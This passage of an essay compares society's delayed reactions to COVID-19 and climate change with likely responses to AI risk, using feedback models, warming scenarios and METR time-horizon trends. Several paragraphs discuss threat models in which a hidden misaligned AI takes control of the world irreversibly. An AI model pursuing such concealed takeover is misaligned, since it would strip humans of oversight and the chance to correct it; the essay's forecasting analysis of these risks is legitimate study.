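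Visits to shops are also a poor measure of infections. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites one study in which US counties with lockdown orders had 30 percent fewer new cases after one week, and another that found a drop of 37 percent after fifteen days. If an order cut transmission by 7 percent, it would take five rounds of infection, or nearly a month, to reduce new cases by 30 percent (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), so a cut that small can't explain the drop in the first week. The orders may have prevented especially risky contacts, since they moved customers from restaurants and bars to food shops. Some of those counties may also have been more cautious to begin with.

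In England, the lockdown seems to have mattered more. Arnold and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases grew by about 21 percent a day at first and by 6 percent after the government advised people to keep their distance. Cases began to fall, by 4 percent a day, only after the lockdown. The growth rate thus dropped by 15 points after the advice and another 10 after the lockdown, though some of those 10 points may reflect growing fear. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use in the UK had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected and only 18 days after the lockdown began. People who died had typically caught the virus about three weeks before, so infections may have started to fall around the time the lockdown began or slightly earlier.

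Other countries relied on advice for much longer. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* examines how the Japanese government changed people's behaviour with requests that had no legal force. It also cites a comparison of Denmark, which restricted businesses and outings by law, with Sweden, which did not. Economic activity fell by similar amounts in both countries. Forecasters who counted only compulsory measures would have missed most of the reaction.

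### A feedback loop

In March 2020, Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that the virus could kill about half a million people in the UK if almost nothing was done to slow it. NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) reports that the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths by the end of 2023. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) subtracts recorded deaths from the half million to suggest that around 300,000 lives were potentially saved. Crediting government policy with all of them assumes that people would otherwise have carried on as normal throughout the pandemic. Wood and colleagues list "Lockdown vs 'do nothing'" among the false dichotomies of the pandemic.

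The Imperial team knew this and said behaviour was unlikely to stay the same. Their figure was a warning, but people often read it as a forecast. The Spectator complains that the team expected 85,000 deaths in Sweden without a lockdown and that fewer than a third of that number died. The gap shows that a model without voluntary changes in behaviour makes a bad forecast, but not that the team misjudged the virus. Even without a lockdown, Sweden's government banned large gatherings and asked people to keep their distance.

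A model can include the reaction by making the spread of the virus depend on the number of deaths. Epidemiologists measure spread by R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose that R would be 3 if nobody took precautions, and that people halve it for every 10 daily deaths per million inhabitants. If D is the number of daily deaths per million, then

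R = 3 × 2^(−D/10)

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula ignores both immunity and the delay between infection and death. With no deaths R is 3, and with 10 deaths per million it is 1.5. It reaches 1 when 2^(D/10) equals 3, which gives

D = 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 16

If fewer than 16 people per million are dying each day, R is above 1, so deaths rise and people become more careful. If more are dying, R is below 1, so deaths fall and people relax. The epidemic therefore settles at 16 deaths per million people per day.

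Without the reaction, one infection would lead to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of spread. A forecaster who left it out would badly misjudge the epidemic's course. But in a country of 67 million people, 16 daily deaths per million is about 1,060 deaths a day, or nearly 390,000 a year. Immunity would lower the number well before the year ended, but the example shows that people can react strongly enough to stop explosive growth and still suffer a very large number of deaths.

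Martin used this idea to explain why R in the United States stayed so close to 1 in the spring of 2020, which would be a strange coincidence if people weren't adjusting their behavior to the news. The blogger Scott Alexander had already speculated about such a control system. Martin thought it might be the first such system to form during a disaster on this scale, because people in earlier pandemics had no daily figures to react to.

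The formula also shows what planning can add. Suppose the government improves ventilation and testing enough to cut transmission by 30 percent, however frightened people are. R without other precautions falls from 3 to 2.1, and the daily toll settles at about 11 deaths per million instead of 16. That saves about a third of the lives, but R does not stay below 1, because people relax as deaths fall. To eliminate the virus, a government has to keep R below 1 even when nobody is dying, which in this example means cutting transmission by more than two-thirds. New Zealand eliminated the virus in 2020 with a strict lockdown and closed borders.

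Martin noted that the outcome also depended on luck. He thought the late measures would have worked perfectly if R had started at 1.5 or 2, and failed if it had started at 8. In the formula, a starting value of 8 raises the toll to 30 deaths per million. But people would then have to cut transmission by seven-eighths to hold R at 1, and many could not do that for long, because they would still have to work, buy food and look after relatives.

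### What later waves did to the claim

In real epidemics, people react late because deaths follow infections by several weeks. They can relax while cases are rising again, then stay cautious after infections have begun to fall, so the epidemic moves in waves. Later in the summer of 2020, Martin reported that R in the United States had swung above and below 1, apparently completing a full cycle. He had not expected the effect to be so stable there.

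Fear kept influencing Americans' behaviour through the following winter. Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Research update drivers of economic decline*, repeated their analysis for the summer of 2020, when many states lifted their orders, and for the winter, when several brought them back. The orders again changed consumer activity by only about 8 percent, and local deaths again reduced it. In the summer people responded mainly to recent deaths, but in the winter they responded more to the total number of deaths since the pandemic began.

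But *A worldwide assessment of COVID-19 pandemic policy fatigue* found that between March and December 2020 people grew tired of physical distancing, though not of wearing masks, which takes little effort and becomes a habit. Fatigue was weaker in countries where people trusted one another, and it partly reversed later in the year, especially in richer countries. People did tire of restrictions, as the British advisers had expected, but that was not a good reason to start late. In the example above, if people become so used to death that it takes 20 daily deaths per million to halve R, rather than 10, the toll doubles to 32.

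England's second lockdown, in November 2020, was less strict than the first, and schools stayed open. Knock and colleagues estimate that R was 0.88 midway through it, compared with 0.68 midway through the first. Without immunity from earlier infections, the 0.88 would have been about 1.05, and the epidemic would have kept growing. *Estimating time-dependent contact* found that contacts on the island of Ireland were already falling before the second lockdown there, but stayed higher during it than during the first or third.

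Governments had far less excuse for delay in the second wave. Scientists had predicted it since early in the pandemic, and governments now had better data and more tests. Hallett called the repeated failures "inexcusable" and thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made England's November lockdown unnecessary. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions but did not introduce a two-week lockdown until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

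In December 2020, all four UK governments were still planning to relax the rules for Christmas while the more infectious Alpha variant spread. They changed their plans only when infections had reached a critical level. In January 2021 the UK was recording more than 1,200 deaths a day, more than at the peak of the first wave. A forecaster who expected governments to learn quickly from the spring would have made the opposite error to sleepwalk bias, by overestimating how quickly they would react.

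A narrower version of Martin's claim still holds. People and governments reacted each time the danger became severe, and they kept doing so for more than a year. But governments repeatedly waited until that point, even when they knew from experience how much harm delay would do.

### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

The strongest part of the reaction to COVID-19, people choosing to isolate themselves, may tell us the least about AI. A reader of Martin's essay objected that the effect might have appeared only because isolation protected the person who isolated. Someone who stayed at home reduced their own risk immediately, whatever their neighbours or government did. An AI company that pauses a dangerous project gives up income and perhaps its lead, while other people get most of the safety benefit. A competitor may also continue the same work. Fear could even make companies hurry. Protection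 from AI would therefore depend more on laws and agreements, and governments reacted more slowly than the public in early 2020.

Large countries still have selfish reasons to act. Before the pandemic, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that the United States should be willing to spend trillions of dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about its own living citizens. With 300 million people and a value of $10 million per life, close to what American regulators use, the sum is

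0.01 × 300 million × $10 million = $30 trillion

This shows that the incentive exists, but not that politicians would believe the risk estimate or agree on what to buy.

People also knew what a hospital was, remembered other epidemics and had an instinctive aversion to infection. Martin himself suggested that an unfamiliar danger, such as misaligned AI, might not provoke the same response. He could imagine a slow takeoff in which people ignore safety researchers and several smaller disasters, then suddenly ban AI development just before the crisis, or just too late.

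People could also see every day how many had died of COVID-19, and the number fell when they became more careful. This made the feedback loop possible and let governments correct a mistake in the next wave. Accidents with AI products might work similarly, because there can be many of them and most will be small. But if a hidden AI takes control once, as in *AI 2027*, people have no daily count to watch beforehand and no chance to correct their mistakes afterward.

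Krakovna's more pessimistic comparison has problems too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who then wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised three. He first argued that the pandemic had brought many new problems, such as worldwide mask shortages, while the underlying causes of misalignment would probably change little as AI systems grew stronger. Other readers answered that governments had also failed at well-understood tasks, such as expanding testing, and Shah agreed that this weakened his argument. Krakovna added that planners could easily have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment.

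Shah's second objection was that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected a slow takeoff to leave several years for the important decisions. He admitted that AI might never produce an obvious crisis that forces people to decide. Finally, he noted that developers can prevent a dangerous AI from being built or released, whereas governments had to deal with a virus that already existed. He thought it fairer to compare AI with what the world did to prevent pandemics before 2020, judged by what people knew then. Krakovna replied that people can also make pandemics less likely, for instance with safer laboratories.

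Some people inferred from COVID-19 that civilisation would also fail to handle AI. Shah pointed out that people had reduced deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. By the same crude logic, AI would do serious damage but not cause extinction. He did not endorse that reasoning, and offered it only to show that the pandemic could support either conclusion.

Barnett thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus went from unknown to worldwide within months. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the economy's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Another reader replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given the world plenty of warning of a pandemic. Krakovna conceded that the events of 2020 better matched a takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation in the years before was a better guide to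 a slow one.

She also doubted that seeing AI everywhere would make people worry about the right thing. If every home had a robot, some owners would take the danger more seriously, but others would say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world. Barnett's argument gives good reason to expect some reaction to AI, such as rules about jobs, fraud or accidents, but less reason to expect a reaction to a danger that people have not yet seen.

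Krakovna later found some evidence that institutions improve with practice. She believed that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, though some banned travel after Omicron was already spreading at home. She hoped that institutions could learn from limited AI disasters in the same way, at least when new warning signs resembled earlier ones. The Inquiry credited the UK's governments with delaying their reopening in 2021 because of the Delta variant, but found that they still had no detailed plans for a variant that could evade the vaccines, although their advisers had repeatedly called this the biggest strategic risk.

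## What does the response to climate change show?

Governments have had more than forty years to react to climate change, whereas most took about two months to react to COVID-19. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. In a 1992 treaty, governments promised to prevent dangerous warming. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a limit of well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and 1.5°C if possible. Few dangers have come with so much notice, so if Adams's law were true, people should have fixed climate change by now.

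### Emissions, promises and policies

Governments have not yet fixed climate change. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with governments' goals every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The summary of the 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting other gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). At those rates, they have risen by more than half since 1990. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

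Newer figures, for CO2 alone, come from the Global Carbon Project. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The fall is uncertain. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 percent drop to a 0.6 percent rise. The fall is also partly due to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes rose, and total CO2 emissions reached a record 43.3 billion tonnes. But the total has grown by only 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before.

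Warming continues even when emissions grow more slowly, because CO2 builds up in the air. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. During the pandemic, people who cut their contacts saw deaths fall within weeks. A country that cuts its emissions doesn't see results that quickly, and it shares the benefit with countries that do nothing.

Governments have promised more than they have done. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses their policies, publishes a separate estimate for each level of effort. These are the figures in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026):

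| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
| Carry out everything they have announced | 1.9°C |

Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports similar estimates from UNEP of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C with pledges. All these estimates have wide margins of error. Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

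Projected warming is 0.8°C lower if governments keep all their promises than if they continue current policies, but the targets for 2030 and 2035 account for only 0.1°C of that difference. The other 0.7°C depends on goals for the middle of the century and later, which future leaders will have to meet. A forecaster who assumes that governments will keep their promises is therefore relying mostly on those future leaders.

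Even the near-term pledges fall far short of the cuts needed. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new ones, and UNEP calculates that carrying them out in full would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 24 percent. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. In the best scenario still possible, emissions fall by 45 percent by 2035, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, and it has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

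Waiting has made it harder to limit warming. If governments had started in 2019, they could have kept warming to 1.5°C, give or take a tenth of a degree, by cutting emissions by 5.0 percent a year until 2030. They would now have to cut emissions by 5.7 percent a year until 2035, and warming would still peak higher.

### How far has expected warming fallen?

The outlook has still improved a good deal. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies has fallen by 0.9°C from 3.6°C in 2015, but all of that improvement had come by 2021. Beament's *World goes over climate cliff* (2026) explains that the estimate stayed at 2.7°C until 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and then went back up. Climate Action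 Tracker concludes that progress in some countries has cancelled out retreat in others for five years in a row, and singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for undoing earlier policies.

Small changes in these estimates are weak evidence of how governments are responding. UNEP's figure for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year, but its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the drop to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker attributes the latest increase in its own estimate mostly to updated data.

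Climate researchers use scenarios to estimate how warm the world would have become without people's efforts, and therefore how much of the improvement those efforts caused. They usually distinguish no-policy baselines from mitigation scenarios, in which governments make a concerted effort to limit climate change. Some baselines leave out even existing policies.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate researchers Hausfather, Peters and Forster compare a large collection of baseline scenarios with one that roughly continues current policies. The baselines average about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the current-policy scenario reaches 2.8°C. They infer that policy and technology together have lowered projected warming by about 0.7°C.

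That number could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the world was really heading for the average baseline. Modellers built many of these scenarios in the late 2010s, when clean energy had already become cheaper, so the baselines include some of the progress they are supposed to leave out. But some of the progress might have happened even if nobody had worried about the climate. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of extreme scenarios, cites a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel. It showed that the carbon in each unit of the world's energy had been falling since 1900, long before any climate policy.

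Dividing the 0.7°C between policy and technology is harder still, and Hausfather and colleagues don't attempt it. They think clean energy would have kept getting cheaper without the Paris Agreement. But governments helped to make it cheap. The US Department of Energy paid for early research on solar panels in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised people who installed them, and China then invested enormous sums in making them. Not all of this was a response to climate change. The American research followed an oil crisis, and China wanted an export industry. A forecaster who considered only how much governments feared warming would therefore have missed much of what reduced it.

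UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. These errors fit Deutsch's explanation better than they fit the younger sibling syndrome. Energy analysts knew governments were subsidising solar panels but did not foresee how cheap the panels would become.

### How RCP8.5 came to be read as a forecast

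The best-known gloomy scenario in climate science is RCP8.5, one of four Representative Concentration Pathways that modellers adopted around 2011 to describe how greenhouse gases might build up during this century. The number means that in 2100 these gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Full climate models take a lot of computing time to run, so researchers wanted a few widely spaced pathways.

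RCP8.5 was the top of that range. Its developers took it from around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. In RCP8.5, CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. This seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade, clean energy was expensive, and hardly anyone drove an electric car.

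RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so a scientist who wanted to compare action with inaction would naturally use it for inaction. Its developers had called it a conservative "business as usual" case. Many studies of heat, floods and crops then presented their RCP8.5 results as what would happen under business as usual, and readers took that to mean the likely outcome. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

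Those readers made two mistakes at once. They took an extreme baseline for a typical one, and they took a baseline for a forecast. Only the second mistake is sleepwalk bias. The figures from Hausfather and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each contributed. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming, the average baseline to 3.5°C, and current policies to 2.8°C:

4.5 − 2.8 = (4.5 − 3.5) + (3.5 − 2.8) = 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7°C

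Picking an extreme baseline therefore accounts for 1.0°C of the error, and ignoring people's reaction accounts for at most 0.7°C, or about two-fifths of the total. People who cite RCP8.5 as proof that humanity responded far better than scientists expected give humanity too much credit.

Criticism of RCP8.5 grew slowly. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged readers of *Nature* to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off, and that the world was more likely heading for about 3°C of warming. They still thought researchers could use the pathway to study extreme risks, as long as they said that was its purpose.

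Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They pointed out that the world's total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched the pathway to within 1 percent. This is weak evidence about what happens later, including whether people will burn five times as much coal in 2100, because the four pathways differ little in their early years.

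A better defence is that warming also depends on how the planet responds to emissions. The climate may be more sensitive to CO2 than scientists think, or warming soils and oceans may absorb less of it. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that current policies carry a 5 percent chance of more than 3.7°C of warming by 2100, and about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more. Researchers at Utrecht University also warn in *New global emission scenarios* that we can't rule out warming above 4°C if emissions are high. These risks are a reason to keep simulating 4°C of warming, but they don't justify calling RCP8.5 business as usual.

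In May 2026 Donald Trump wrote that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was "wrong, wrong, wrong". McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, reply that the IPCC does not develop the scenarios and has not called any of them wrong, and that the world is still on course for 2.5 to 3°C. These points are correct, but Trump's attack worked because so many people had presented the scenario as a prediction rather than a stress test, which would not be discredited if it didn't happen.

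### Scenarios without a no-policy world

Modellers have replaced RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the scenarios that climate models will use for the next IPCC assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, they judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions.

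The new set has no baseline without climate policy. In its seven scenarios, governments continue, strengthen or weaken their present policies. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that these lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. The medium scenario, which resembles today's policies, reaches 2.9°C in its final version. In the highest, governments choose to roll back their policies and clean energy spreads more slowly, whereas RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy at all.

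Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the new scenarios. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and require only that the highest scenario be as high as plausible and the lowest as low as plausible. Pielke doubts that readers will distinguish plausible scenarios from forecasts. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he criticises a *New York Times* essay in which Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called the scenarios "forecasts". He is right that they are not forecasts, and it is striking that Hausfather co-wrote the essay after doing so much to stop people reading RCP8.5 as one. Pielke would use the range from 2.3°C to 3.0°C as a reference and treat the highest scenario only as an exploration.

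The new ceiling might also be too low. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity will emit more CO2 in 2026 than any year before*, points out that CO2 emissions are currently above even the highest of the main new scenarios, which is embarrassing for a set meant to reflect recent trends. But this argument has the same weakness as the 2020 defence of RCP8.5, because one year's emissions are weak evidence about the next 74.

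The designers also deliberately leave out people's reaction to climate damage. Every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage. Other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate the damage, so the designers keep it out of the economic assumptions. This matters most in the hottest scenario. People who lived through 3.3°C of warming would probably lose income, move house and vote for different politicians, but in the scenario they carry on as if the weather had not changed. Van Vuuren and colleagues state this assumption openly and judge their scenarios plausible only under it. An author of an AI scenario who left out the public's reaction to accidents could state that omission and qualify the scenario's plausibility in the same way.

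### A forecast of a forceful response

Analysts at the Inevitable Policy Response project took the opposite view, arguing that governments could not put off serious climate action forever. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported network of investors, launched the project in 2018 because it thought financial markets were ignoring future climate policy. The analysts argued that as the damage grew, pressure from voters, businesses and security officials would force governments to act, and that the longer governments waited, the more abrupt their response would be. Investors who assumed that nothing would change could lose a lot of money.

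Unlike most climate scenarios, this one was meant as a forecast of what governments would do. In 2019 the analysts predicted a forceful response by 2025, partly because the Paris Agreement required governments to review their progress in 2023 and submit new pledges two years later. Their central forecast in 2021 implied that warming would be held to about 1.8°C.

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in the country's history, and the European Union agreed to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. But in 2025 Congress repealed many of the American law's subsidies, and in December the European Commission proposed softening the rule on cars. Countries' new pledges arrived roughly on schedule, but they would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

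The prediction of a forceful response by 2025 therefore failed. Nobody can check the forecast of 1.8°C until much later. Comparing it directly with the 2.7°C that Climate Action Tracker expects from current policies would be unfair, since governments will surely change some of them. But 1.8°C is lower even than the 1.9°C expected if every government does everything it has announced, so governments would have to do slightly more than that for the forecast to come true.

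The weakest part of the argument was the step from damage to action. A forecaster can correctly predict that pressure will build but misjudge when politicians will give in to it. Climate Action Tracker attributes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 to climate change, and describes a catastrophic disaster in Nepal that August. In November it found no overall acceleration in policy. Governments may yet respond to that year's events, but growing harm has not so far produced the abrupt change that the project called inevitable.

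### Too little for the goal, too much for the baseline

Modellers have now narrowed their range of emissions scenarios at both ends. They lowered the top partly because governments and companies did more than the old baselines assumed, and raised the bottom because people did less than the old low scenarios required. UNEP's previous path to 1.5°C, for example, assumed that emissions would start falling in 2020, but they did not. In the lowest new scenario, warming still returns to roughly 1.5°C by 2100, but only after peaking at around 1.8°C and with large-scale removal of CO2 from the air.

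The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. From the average of 3.5°C, people needed to cut projected warming by 1.5°C to hold it to 2°C. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that people have cut it by about 0.7°C, a little under half of what was needed. If the world was heading for only 3°C, they have cut 0.2°C of the required 1.0°C, or a fifth. Most or all of the gain could disappear if governments repeal their climate policies, as in the highest new scenario.

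On any of these figures, Adams's law has failed so far, despite decades of warning, and the assumption that nothing would change has failed too. Judged by the climate record, an AI scenario would be less realistic if governments, companies and engineers ignored a visible danger for decades, or if they did everything necessary because the warnings were clear.

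## What decides whether a reaction comes in time?

People reacted to COVID-19 within months and to climate change over decades. A forecaster therefore learns more by asking when people will react to AI, and whether that will be soon enough, than by asking whether they will react at all.

### Schubert's five conditions

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* lists five conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe:

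- It arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily see it coming. Schubert's examples are the 2008 financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.
- People can see it coming, but other concerns feel more urgent, especially to voters. Climate change is the example.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way, as with the First World War and, again, climate change.
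- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, poor visibility and low salience keep people from noticing a danger in time, while conflict and technical difficulty keep them from dealing with it once they have noticed. All five could apply to AI, but different scenarios depend on different ones. Evidence that voters worry about AI counts against a scenario in which nobody cares, but not against *AI 2027*, where the public is hostile to AI and the race with China continues anyway.

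A simple example shows what goes wrong when forecasters expect the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, as Schubert suspected they do. Suppose that four dangers in five are easy and people fail to stop 10 percent of them, while the rest are hard and people fail to stop 80 percent. The overall failure rate is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24

A forecaster who gives every danger a 40 percent chance of not being stopped is too pessimistic about dangers that are easy to stop and too optimistic about those that are hard to stop. Lowering the figure to 24 percent would remove the bias on average, but it would make the forecasts for the hard dangers more overoptimistic. If AI is a hard case, a forecaster who has just learned about sleepwalk bias could easily correct in the wrong direction.

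Martin and Kokotajlo raised further factors in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* and the comments below it. A strong reaction seems more likely if people understand the danger intuitively, remember a similar disaster, trust one another enough to agree on the facts, are certain that the threat is real, and think they can do something about it. Martin thought trust helped explain why Japan, Denmark and Sweden had done better against COVID-19 than their governments' measures would suggest. Misaligned AI is an unfamiliar and uncertain threat, and experts disagree about whether anyone can fix it.

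The discussion also complicates Schubert's point about speed. A danger that grows suddenly leaves less time to act, but it is easier to notice than one that grows a little every year. People may therefore respond best to a danger that develops over months, because it would alarm them and still leave time to act.

### Five steps from danger to effect

A reaction has to pass through several steps, and each one takes time:

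| Step | What has to happen | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees a sign of the danger | Secrecy, gradual change |
| Agree | Enough people with power accept that it is real | Ambiguous evidence, low trust |
| Decide | They choose what to do | Free-riding, conflict, other priorities |
| Carry out | Officials, companies or the public do it | Missing staff, equipment or knowledge |
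| Take effect | The danger shrinks | Harm already on its way |

The response lag is the sum of these delays. A reaction can work only if

notice + agree + decide + carry out + take effect < time until the harm cannot be undone

It must also be strong enough. A prompt but feeble law would satisfy the inequality and still fail.

A slow reaction can still come in time. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and it still worked because the ozone layer can recover. If a misaligned AI took control of the world, people probably couldn't undo it, so the deadline for reacting would be the takeover itself or some earlier point after which nobody could prevent it.

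The steps can also overlap. Officials can draft a law while scientists are still arguing, and manufacturers can stockpile equipment before anyone decides to use it. With more preparation, governments could have reacted strongly to COVID-19 sooner.

### How far AI could advance in 18 months

Suppose it takes 2 months to notice a danger from AI, 6 to agree that it is real, 4 to decide on a law, 5 to carry it out and 1 for it to take effect. The total is 18 months, which would be quick for a major law.

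METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one measure of what could happen in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times human experts on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it should complete half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, an 18-month lag spans five doublings:

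18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, and a 32-fold rise would take that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If officials began to worry about an AI that could do a three-day job, AI would be able to do a five-month project by the time they finished the rules. Cutting the lag to 9 months would reduce the rise to less than 6-fold.

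ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the 18-month rise between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The analysis could not rule out a bias from METR hiring stronger experts for the harder tasks.

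Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on its continuation, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length above 30 minutes. Nobody knows whether that remains true for tasks that take months.

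A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A lower starting point would not change the 32-fold rise, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart predicts. If that continues, governments have more time than the example suggests.

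Evidence also suggests that progress is speeding up. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AI probably drove much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wider estimate as roughly a doubling of the pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If the 3.6-month doubling time halved, an 18-month lag would span ten doublings, a rise of about 1,000-fold.

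These numbers don't measure danger. An AI with a horizon 32 times as long is not 32 times as harmful, and the ability that makes a catastrophe possible could appear early in the 18 months or long after they end.

Kokotajlo asked how slow takeoff would have to be for a late reaction to do any good. At minimum, the time left after the first visible sign must exceed the response lag. In a takeoff lasting several years, a government with an 18-month lag could respond, see what went wrong and respond again. In the few months that *AI 2027* allows, only measures prepared in advance would help.

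### The missing fire alarm

Agreeing that the danger is real could be the slowest part of reacting. Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people may not agree until it is too late.

The essay starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, somebody would have reacted in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). But five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while watching the others, who were also trying to look calm. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reacted.

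Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expects no event to do this for AGI, because people can always explain away a single advance. For example, a computer's win over the world chess champion in 1997 showed partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for machines than people had assumed.

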